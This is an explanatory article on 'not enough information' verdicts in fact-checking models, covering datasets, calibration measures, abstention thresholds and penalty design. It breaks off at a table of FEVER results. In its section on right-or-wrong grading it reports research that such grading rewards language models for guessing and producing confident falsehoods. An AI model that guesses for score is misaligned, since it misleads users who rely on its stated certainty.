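# When the evidence does not settle a claim: "not enough information" verdicts in fact-checking models, their calibration, and the effect of training penalties

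## What fact-checking models decide, and how their confidence is measured

Automated fact-checking uses software to test claims against evidence. In most systems, one component picks out a claim worth checking, another searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a model, today usually a large language model, takes the claim and the passages and returns a verdict. In this last stage, called claim verification, the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. The label for the third case is *not enough information* (NEI).

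Supported and refuted are *definite verdicts*. "Not enough information" (NEI) is a finding about the evidence, though people often treat it as a non-answer. It can be right or wrong, and a model can give it with more or less confidence. A model's confidence, and how readily it gives a definite verdict, depend partly on its training. Developers now tune language models with rewards for right answers and sometimes with penalties for wrong ones, and these penalties reduce the expected reward from guessing.

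### A verdict on a claim and its evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, write a verification case as (c, E, y), where c is the claim, E is a set of evidence passages and y is the label. A verifier is then a function of two arguments:

V(c, E) ∈ {supported, refuted, NEI}

Given a claim c and evidence E, a fact-checking model should return *supported* when E gives good reason to believe c is true, *refuted* when E gives good reason to believe c is false, and *not enough information* (NEI) when E does neither. Because the verdict depends on E, NEI describes the claim and evidence together, never the claim alone.

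*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", that a verifier needs three separate passages to support. Varying the evidence given to the verifier produces every possible verdict on this claim.

| Evidence in the packet | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. | Supported |
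| Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Lisbon, Portugal. | Refuted |
| Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. | NEI |
| Mira founded Acme. One biography has her born in Alder, a city in France; another has her born in Lisbon, Portugal. | Conflicting evidence, where the scheme has such a label |

Suppose that Mira really was born in France. The claim is then true in all four rows, but none of the verdicts changes, because the verifier judges the claim only against the packet, whether or not the packet is accurate or complete. If the packet contains the Alder passage but doesn't say where Alder is, the right answer is still NEI. If it contains only the mistaken Lisbon passage, the right answer is still *refuted*.

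The two-passage Alder packet lacks *evidence sufficiency*, meaning enough evidence to settle the claim either way. It is a *hard NEI* because its passages are on topic but still fall short. A packet about football would make an easy NEI. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) made sufficiency a task of its own by deleting words or sentences from good evidence and asking whether the remainder was still enough. For example, the evidence for the claim that *Vedam* is a drama film describes it as "a 2010 Indian drama film". Without the word "drama", the sentence is still about the right film but no longer settles the claim.

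Researchers train and test verifiers on public datasets of labelled claims, which differ in what E is. In the best-known early dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, then checked them against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. SciFact, introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), has 1,409 claims about scientific findings, each labelled against individual abstracts of research articles. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) has about 26,000 claims that need facts from as many as four Wikipedia articles. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) pairs 4,568 real claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations with questions and answers drawn from the web.

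So the same label means different things in different datasets. In FEVER, NEI means that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. In SciFact, it means that one particular abstract does not settle it. In AVeriTeC, an annotator could give the label after searching for ten minutes without finding enough evidence, and a second annotator, who had only the questions and answers, then had to reach the same verdict independently.

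### Silence and contradiction

A packet that never touches on the claimed fact does not contradict it. This silence rule sounds too obvious to need writing down, yet models break it, and some developers now spell it out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, to check claims from them against Wikipedia and selected websites. Their prompt allows "refuted" only where the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim. It adds, under the heading of a critical rule, "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence", and gives three worked examples:

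- The claim has a school founded in 1920 and the evidence has it founded in 1850. The verdict is *refuted*.
- The claim is the same, and the evidence covers only the school's location in Paris and its art programmes. The verdict is *insufficient*, which is this prompt's name for NEI.
- The claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum, and the evidence amounts to a remark that there is no mention of the Bauhaus. The verdict is again *insufficient*.

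Even given this, the model sometimes answered "refuted" when the evidence was merely missing. Saeed and Razniewski added a program that searches the explanation for each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds one. The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human expert who checked 33 verdicts of each kind against Wikipedia evidence agreed with 31 of the "insufficient" verdicts and 27 of the "refuted" ones. These samples are small, but Saeed and Razniewski had expected the problems to be in the "refuted" verdicts.

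Some datasets use a less strict rule. The annotation guidelines of both FEVER and AVeriTeC discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", given evidence that she is a Colombian singer. FEVER labels the claim "not enough information" (NEI), because people can hold two citizenships and annotators are not allowed to use outside knowledge. AVeriTeC labels it *refuted*, on the reasoning that so much has been published about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have turned up.

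AVeriTeC's guidelines count a failed search as evidence only when the annotator could expect to find a record if one existed. For the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, annotators found no earlier one, but an old curfew might easily have left no trace on the internet, so the label is NEI. Another example is the claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown. Annotators found no such announcement, which would have counted as refutation if the same government body had published its other announcements where the annotator could read them. The official channels did not publish in English, so the label is again NEI.

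Finding no evidence for a claim lowers its probability to the extent that the claim, if true, would have left a trace in the places searched. The slogan in the LLMpedia prompt is therefore too strong as a statement about probability, but it is probably a wise instruction for a cheap model, because judging which traces to expect takes outside knowledge that the packet does not contain. However, the two conventions give opposite labels to the same case, so a model that learned one will score lower under the other even if it reads the evidence correctly.

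Under FEVER's guidelines, evidence that gives a different value from the claim refutes it if only one value is possible. A person has one place of birth, so Lisbon refutes the claim about Acme's founder. A person can have several citizenships, jobs or film roles, so evidence of a different one does not by itself refute a claim. Annotators do not always apply this test carefully. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that a *Planet of the Apes* sequel is a horror film, with evidence that it is science fiction. The reference label is *refuted*. Their model answered NEI, which is defensible under the one-value test because a film can be both.

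### Claims with several parts, and evidence on both sides

Many claims join two statements. If the evidence refutes either one, the verdict on the whole claim is *refuted*. If the evidence supports one but does not settle the other, the whole claim is unsettled too. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give both rules for claims that annotators cannot split. They make an exception for causal claims, such as "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies", where annotators must label the causal link rather than the two statements.

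The rule about one refuted part applies only to parts that the claim asserts outright. Jiang and colleagues give an example where it does not apply. The claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American, and the evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film came out in 2008, but annotators must work from the sentence in front of them.) The right verdict is NEI even though "English" clashes with "American", because the claim is only that some such film exists, and Bale could have made another one that year with an American director.

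Trained annotators also find it hard to tell *refuted* claims from NEI ones. For HoVer, Jiang and colleagues had five people label each claim and kept the claims on which at least three agreed. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100, only 63% of the labels matched the majority. The team then merged *refuted* and NEI into a single label, "not supported", and agreement rose to 90%. The merge is practical for a dataset meant mainly to test retrieval, but it makes HoVer's published labels useless for studying NEI. The low agreement before the merge also means that some of the "errors" models make on NEI cases are on claims that people disagree about too.

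Evidence can also fail to settle a claim because sources conflict. In an example from Wadden and colleagues, one abstract supports the claim that coronavirus patients responded well to the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir, and another refutes it. SciFact handles this by labelling each claim-abstract pair separately, with no overall verdict. AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, which also covers claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when she has only ever run unopposed. This label applies to 6.4% of the training claims, compared with 56.8% refuted, 27.6% supported and 9.2% not enough evidence. When a dataset has only three labels, Pavlíček and colleagues convert a verdict of conflicting evidence into NEI. This is defensible, but it combines two situations that call for different next steps, since more searching may help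 when evidence is missing, while conflicting sources have to be weighed.

### Memory is not evidence

A large language model has learned from a great deal of text in training, but that text is not part of the evidence packet. If the packet is empty, a verifier that follows the definition must answer "not enough information" (NEI) to every claim, including the claim that Paris is in France.

Ordinary accuracy scores do not show whether a model based its verdicts on the evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged AVeriTeC's development claims without evidence. It matched the reference label on 53.2% of them, while InFact, a full fact-checking system built on the same model, reached 72.4% using archived web pages. The 53.2% is weak evidence that GPT-4o remembered the facts, because 61.0% of the claims are labeled *refuted*, and a program that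 always gave that answer would have scored higher. HoVer provides a clearer sign that a model can do better than guessing without evidence. Its development and test sets are split evenly between two labels, and a verifier that read only the claims was right on 63.7%. Memory may not fully explain that result, since the wording of a claim can also reveal its label.

Under FEVER's scoring, a definite verdict counts only if the system also returns the right evidence sentences. For the first system that Thorne and colleagues built, this requirement cut accuracy from 50.91% to 31.87%.

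But interpreting a passage always takes some background knowledge. Treating a fall in viral load as support for the claim about lopinavir and ritonavir requires knowing that such a fall is good for the patient, which the abstract does not explain. FEVER's annotators are supposed to apply common sense without using their knowledge of the world, which is hard to do. If a passage said that Acme's founder was born in Lyon, few people would need another passage placing Lyon in France to conclude that the founder was born in France. A reasonable rule is to allow background knowledge for interpreting the passages but require the disputed fact itself to come from them.

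### NEI, abstention and a doubtful verdict

Suppose a verifier assigns probabilities to the three verdicts. For one claim, it gives supported 0.05, refuted 0.05 and not enough information (NEI) 0.90. For another, it gives supported 0.48, refuted 0.42 and NEI 0.10.

The first output is a confident NEI because the model assigns nearly all its probability to the packet leaving the claim open. The second is a definite verdict, *supported*, with low confidence. The model assigns most of its probability to the packet settling the claim, but splits it between *supported* and *refuted*, as might happen when the evidence contains a double negative or requires a tricky calculation. A cautious system might return no verdict in the second case, which is called *abstention*, because 0.48 falls below some threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors would do.

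"Not enough information" (NEI) verdicts, low-confidence verdicts and abstentions need to be scored differently. An NEI verdict is wrong if the evidence provided was enough to settle the claim. A low-confidence "supported" verdict is right or wrong like any other "supported" verdict. An abstention cannot be wrong, but it leaves the claim unanswered, so a system that abstains on every claim is useless.

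Much of the literature uses the words loosely. Pavlíček and colleagues, for instance, write "abstention" for a verdict of NEI, and their own results show why the wording matters. In their system a program checks each reply from the model and replaces a verdict that fails a check with NEI. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right passage, and its written reasoning reached the right conclusion, *refuted*, but it then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to NEI. In one of their test conditions 33 claims with a definite reference label, and with the complete reference evidence in the packet, came out as NEI. In 15 of them the model itself had answered NEI. In the other 18 the program had overruled it. An accuracy table would show 33 cases of excessive caution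 by the model, which is wrong for more than half of them. (Crashes and malformed replies they do count separately, as failures.)

### Measuring verdicts and confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. Researchers can prompt the model for this number, as LLMpedia does by requiring a value between 0 and 1 beside each verdict. They can also read it from the model's output probabilities, as in the example with three verdicts above. These two values can differ. For a verdict of NEI, a confidence of 0.9 means the model assigns a 90% chance that the packet does not settle the claim. It does not measure how likely the claim is to be true.

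The usual measures are easiest to follow on a handful of cases. Here are ten invented ones.

| Case | Right verdict | Model's verdict | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | Supported | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | Supported | Supported | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | Supported | Supported | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | Supported | NEI | 0.6 | No |
| 5 | Refuted | Refuted | 0.9 | Yes |
| 6 | Refuted | Refuted | 0.6 | Yes |
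| 7 | NEI | Supported | 0.9 | No |
| 8 | NEI | Refuted | 0.6 | No |
| 9 | NEI | NEI | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 | NEI | NEI | 0.6 | Yes |

Accuracy is 7 out of 10. *Recall* for NEI is the share of true NEI cases that the model labels NEI, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. *Precision* for NEI is the share of the model's NEI verdicts that are right, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. *F1* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.57 for NEI. The F1 is 0.75 for *supported* and 0.80 for *refuted*, and the unweighted average over the three labels, *macro-F1*, is 0.71. A model can therefore have a fairly high average score while missing half of the unresolved cases.

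The meaning of "precision" can differ between papers. Saeed and Razniewski define it as supported claims divided by supported plus refuted claims, which excludes unverifiable ones. For encyclopedia subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, precision by this definition is 98.3%, although the evidence supported only 57.6% of the claims and did not settle 41.8%.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration error* is measured by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80% are right, and five at 0.6, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, which is good. But a model that is well calibrated overall can still be overconfident on claims the evidence doesn't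 settle. In this example, the correct verdict for four of the ten claims is "not enough information" (NEI), and on those four the model's average confidence is 0.675 while its accuracy is 0.50.

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Case 1 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the confident mistake in case 7 contributes 0.81, and the average over all ten cases is 0.205.

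*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table's 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones form 21 such pairs, which score 13 points in total, so the AUROC is 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A well-calibrated model can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.21, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

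*Coverage* is the share of cases on which a system gives an answer. If this system abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8, coverage drops to 50% and accuracy on the answered cases rises from 70% to 80%. The threshold removes two wrong answers and three correct ones, including both correct NEI verdicts. It does not remove the error in case 7, where the model called an unresolved claim supported with a confidence of 0.9.

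### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program or another model assigns it a number called the *reward*, and the training step adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Many of the experiments on confidence use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only an answer's reward relative to the others in its group matters. The update uses each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the right label for a claim is NEI, and only one of the model's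 four verdicts is NEI. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The NEI answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to answer NEI on similar claims. If none of the four verdicts were NEI, every reward and advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from that claim about when to answer NEI.

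## When a definite verdict is worth giving

Suppose a verifier assigns *supported* a probability of 0.55. Whether it should return that verdict depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do compared with the benefit of a right one. Once someone assigns numbers to the harm and the benefit, the decision depends on whether the probability is above a threshold.

### Chow's rule

Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

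p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is the better choice only when this expression is above 0, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 in a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. The threshold is 0.50 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.82 for λ = 4.5. With no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making.

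The ten invented cases in the previous section (five verdicts at 0.9 confidence, four of them right, and five at 0.6, three of them right) make a small test of the rule. The model's total score depends on λ and on which verdicts it returns:

| λ | Threshold | Return all ten | Return only the five at 0.9 | Abstain on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
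| 4.5 | 0.82 | −6.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The rule picks the best column for the first three penalties but fails at λ = 4.5. The model's stated probability of 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.82, but only 80% of those verdicts are right, so returning them loses half a point. The rule needs accurate probabilities, so even a slightly overconfident model can lose points by following it. Training a model on this payoff does not guarantee that it will follow the rule either, as *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves for one common training set-up.

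### Three verdicts and two penalties

Claim verification needs a second penalty, because NEI can be wrong too. Let the right label score 1, a wrong definite verdict −λ, and an NEI verdict on a claim that the evidence does settle −μ. If the verifier's probabilities for the three labels are s, r and n, the expected scores are

- *supported*: s − λ(1 − s)
- *refuted*: r − λ(1 − r)
- NEI: n − μ(1 − n)

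A claim might have s = 0.55, r = 0.05 and n = 0.40 because the packet nearly settles it but one link in the chain of evidence is doubtful.

| Penalties | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = μ = 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | not offered | Supported |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.40 | not offered | NEI |
| λ = μ = 1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.20 | not offered | Supported |
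| λ = μ = 2 | −0.35 | −1.85 | −0.80 | 0 | Abstain |

The evidence and the probabilities are the same in every row. With μ at 0, a λ of just over one third is enough to change the verdict in this case from *supported* to NEI. Raising μ to match λ changes it back, because equal penalties apply the same formula to every label, so the three verdicts always rank from most to least probable. Equal penalties can push all three scores below 0, but that matters only if the verifier is allowed to abstain.

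When *refuted* is out of the question, so that n = 1 − s, the condition for a definite verdict over NEI simplifies to

s > (1 + λ) / (2 + λ + μ)

This gives 0.50 whenever the penalties are equal, 0.67 for λ = 1 and μ = 0, and 0.80 for λ = 3 and μ = 0.

A μ of 0 has a worse effect when the doubt is between *supported* and *refuted*, as in the earlier example with *supported* at 0.48, *refuted* at 0.42 and NEI at 0.10. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, *supported* has an expected score of −0.04 and NEI has 0.10. NEI is therefore the best choice, even though the verifier gives it a 90% probability of being wrong. Allowing the verifier to abstain for a score of 0 does not help, because an unpenalised NEI never scores below 0. With μ = 1, the expected score of NEI drops to −0.80, and abstaining has the highest expected score, as it should.

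### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use λ = 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still produce confident falsehoods despite training meant to prevent them. (A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) They show formally that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", then "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model's confidence in its answer, because any guess has some chance of earning the point.

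Two models might each know the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test. One declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guesser ahead, 64 to 60, although it has made 36 false statements and the other model none. If each wrong answer loses a point (λ = 1), the guesser scores 28 and the other model still scores 60. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the version that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds no clear answer.

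Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would read "Answer only if you are > t confident", and then explain that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. This applies Chow's rule in reverse, calculating the penalty from the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE for engineering applicants and older versions of the American SAT.

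Stating the target matters because no single threshold suits every penalty, and a model that isn't given the penalty can't apply the right one. If the prompt states the target, the same model can apply the best threshold for each penalty. Testers can also ask the same questions at several targets and check whether the error rate falls as it should when the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this property *behavioural calibration*, and it does not require the model to state a probability.

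Models do respond to payoffs in a prompt, though not exactly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and also asked for a confidence figure and listed some principles such as telling the truth. Where abstaining earns credit, the threshold is

(score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

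which here is 1.4/2 = 0.70. On PopQA, a set of questions that leans towards obscure facts, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the payoffs and the rest of the prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of those were wrong. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut coverage much further, to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for a small Llama model. So the stated payoffs gave better control than the plain instruction. But a model applying a threshold of 0.70 to accurate probabilities would be right on more than 70% of the answers it gave, and GPT-5 mini was right on about 64%.

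### When NEI is one of the graded answers

The proof that "I don't know" is never the best choice depends on that answer always scoring 0. In claim verification, a "not enough information" (NEI) verdict earns the full point whenever the evidence leaves the claim open. Right-or-wrong grading therefore has no built-in bias against NEI, because it rewards choosing the most probable label, which may be NEI.

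A verifier can therefore use NEI as a guess. If it can extract nothing useful from a packet, it should score best by choosing the most common label. In AVeriTeC that label is *refuted*, so NEI is a poor guess. On a test set made up mostly of unresolved claims, the most common label would be NEI, and a verifier that guessed it without using the evidence would appear cautious.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy creates problems if NEI is treated as "I don't know." If NEI always scores 0, a verifier that correctly finds a gap in the evidence scores no higher than one that returns nothing. If a correct NEI scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, NEI has no penalty for being wrong, as described above, and a higher λ only strengthens the incentive to choose it. The confidence target works if it applies to all three verdicts and abstention is a fourth option that scores 0.

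### Scoring abstention on leaderboards

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposed that public leaderboards should treat declining to answer as a separate outcome from answering correctly or wrongly. They would report each model's score (correct answers minus λ times wrong answers), abstention rate and calibration, with separate figures for questions that can't be answered from the information the model has. No single λ suits both creative writing and medical advice, so the leaderboards would publish rankings for a range of λ values. Varying λ alone is enough, because any sensible set of rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions gives the same ranking as some value of λ.

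Ravikumar re-scored published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, to show that this changes how the models rank. The models date from 2024, so the table is of interest only for the scoring. It shows four of the eight models ranked.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 (rank) | Score at λ = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
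| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| A program that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The obvious objection is that a silent program with no knowledge beats every model, as the last row shows. Ravikumar accepts this as a correct result of penalizing errors. A model beats total silence exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold, and the best accuracy here, o1-preview's 47%, is below 0.50. At lower thresholds, the models with some knowledge outscore the silent program, which is why he wants results published for the whole range. That seems right, but it also means that a buyer would learn very little about the models' knowledge from a leaderboard with only one, high λ.

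Another objection is that developers have already made models more willing to decline by training them for honesty, without changing the benchmarks. Ravikumar grants this progress but cites a result from the benchmark AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average covers only two pairs of models, so it is weak support for his claim that new scoring is necessary. The case that new scoring would be an easy improvement is much stronger. For fairness, he also asks for abstention rates and accuracy by group on questions of equal difficulty, because a single overall score would hide it if a model declined medical questions more often in Swahili than in English.

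For fact-checking, wrong labels are probably the most serious difficulty. A penalty lowers the score of any answer that disagrees with the label, even when the label is mistaken or debatable. At λ = 3, the annotator who matched 63% of HoVer's original labels would score 0.63 − 3 × 0.37 = −0.48 per claim, which is worse than abstaining on every claim. Large penalties only make sense on claims where competent readers agree.

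### Choosing the penalties

Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that harm varies too much between problems, applications and users for a benchmark to capture it. They settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but openly stated. A fact-checking service has actual readers, so it needs a less arbitrary penalty. It can set the penalty, λ, by asking how many right verdicts would make up for one wrong one. If the answer is three, λ is 3, and the service should withhold any definite verdict whose probability of being right is below 0.75.

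If a person reviews each verdict along with its evidence, some of the errors never reach the public, and λ can be lower. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people true-or-false verdicts from an AI system on real claims, with two evidence documents one click away. The participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so readers with evidence at hand caught many errors but still missed some. They also used more of the verdicts given with high certainty (63%) than of those given with low certainty (47%).

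The right size for μ depends on what happens after an unwarranted NEI. If the claim goes to a human fact-checker, the NEI takes some of that person's time, and μ can be small. If the public sees NEI as the label, a false claim keeps circulating without being labelled false, and μ should be larger. People seem to mind needless doubt less than confident error. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports eight interviews in which participants found a low-confidence answer that turned out right confusing but acceptable, while a confident wrong answer would put them off using the system again. That favours λ > μ, though the imagined reactions of eight people are weak evidence about harm.

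Readers also do not take "we can't tell" as neutral. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) showed 11,145 young American adults rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes had listed as unproven, some with a tag and some without. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 on a five-point scale compared with no tag, about as much as "Mostly False" did. "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no significant difference, which is another reason to distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

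DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed people 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 percentage points. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by 13 points. Taken at face value, the "unsure" verdicts did about 70% as much harm as the wrong ones, which would put μ at about 0.7λ. But the 9-point figure comes from two headlines and the 13-point figure from four, and the model is long out of date.

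Differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement between the two experiments. Park and colleagues used a tag attributed to fact-checkers who lacked information, while ChatGPT's replies often opened with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support. Either way, setting μ to 0 treats an unwarranted NEI as harmless, and both experiments are evidence against that. If readers take NEI to mean "probably false", an unwarranted NEI does most of its harm when the claim is true, so a service could reasonably set a higher μ for true claims than for false ones. It could also reasonably split λ, which so far has set the same penalty for calling an unresolved claim *supported* as for calling a refuted one *supported*.

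### What a wrong answer does to a reader's own doubt

A wrong verdict leaves readers no worse off if they would have believed the falsehood anyway, but it harms those who would otherwise have said "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often this second case occurs. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible and only bad advice could show whether people were giving up their own judgement.

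In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These payoffs correspond to λ = 1, so those participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure.

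| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Declined, no AI, with money | Declined, AI, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: confidence also measured | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payoffs at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown without asking | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment with money at stake, people without the AI got 33% of the questions right and 46% wrong, and lost an average of about 1.3 cents a question. People with the AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost about 6.4 cents a question, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

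The confidence ratings help explain the second loss. With money at stake, average confidence was 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 74% sure should answer when λ = 1, so people with AI access were mostly acting sensibly on confidence that the wrong advice had inflated. People without it answered too often even given their own low confidence. Money made people a little more careful. When the AI was available, they consulted it less often and got more answers right, and in the third experiment they declined to answer 6 to 9 points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of that.

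The experiments used trivia questions with small stakes and an AI that was nearly always wrong, which is unusual. Nobody has yet tested whether the rate at which people decline to answer falls as much when the advice is usually right. The participants also saw no evidence, unlike the 208 people who rejected nearly two thirds of the wrong fact-checks. But for a service that shows a verdict without evidence, the experiments are a reason to set λ higher than the error rate alone would suggest, since many of the readers it misleads would otherwise have withheld judgment.

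## How insufficient-evidence examples are built and what they teach

Rewards and penalties can teach a verifier to recognise missing evidence only if some of its training examples have evidence missing. When a claim is supported or refuted, annotators record the sentences that settle it, but an NEI claim has no such sentences. FEVER's training set contains 35,639 NEI claims, all of them without evidence. A verifier needs a packet to read, so whoever trains it must choose the text to pair with each NEI claim, and that choice determines much of what the verifier learns.

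### Six ways to fill the packet

Qiu and colleagues catalogue the usual choices. For the earlier claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, the packets might look like this:

| Construction | Possible packet | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "No evidence found." | The fixed wording, or the length |
| Unrelated text | A passage about the offside rule | The change of topic |
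| Predictable position | The last sentence of whatever article the claim came from | The position |
| Keyword near-miss | Acme's founder opened the company's first office in France. | Very little |
| Cited but not decisive | Mira founded Acme with a loan from her aunt. | Very little |
| One fact removed | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. | Very little |

To make a near-miss, the researcher ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, usually with a formula called BM25, and keeps high-ranking passages that don't settle it. For the fifth kind, the researcher takes a document cited in connection with the claim and picks text that annotators did not mark as decisive. The last three constructions are meant to produce hard NEI examples, but they can fail because a passage that nobody marked as decisive may still settle the claim.

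### What FEVER, SciFact and HoVer do

FEVER's "not enough information" claims come without evidence, so Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of supplying it. One used a sentence drawn at random from Wikipedia, and the other used a sentence from the page their search tool ranked closest to the claim. They trained the same model on each version.

| NEI evidence in training | Accuracy with the annotators' evidence | Accuracy in the full system |
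|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 23.5% |
| Sentence from the nearest page | 80.8% | 32.6% |

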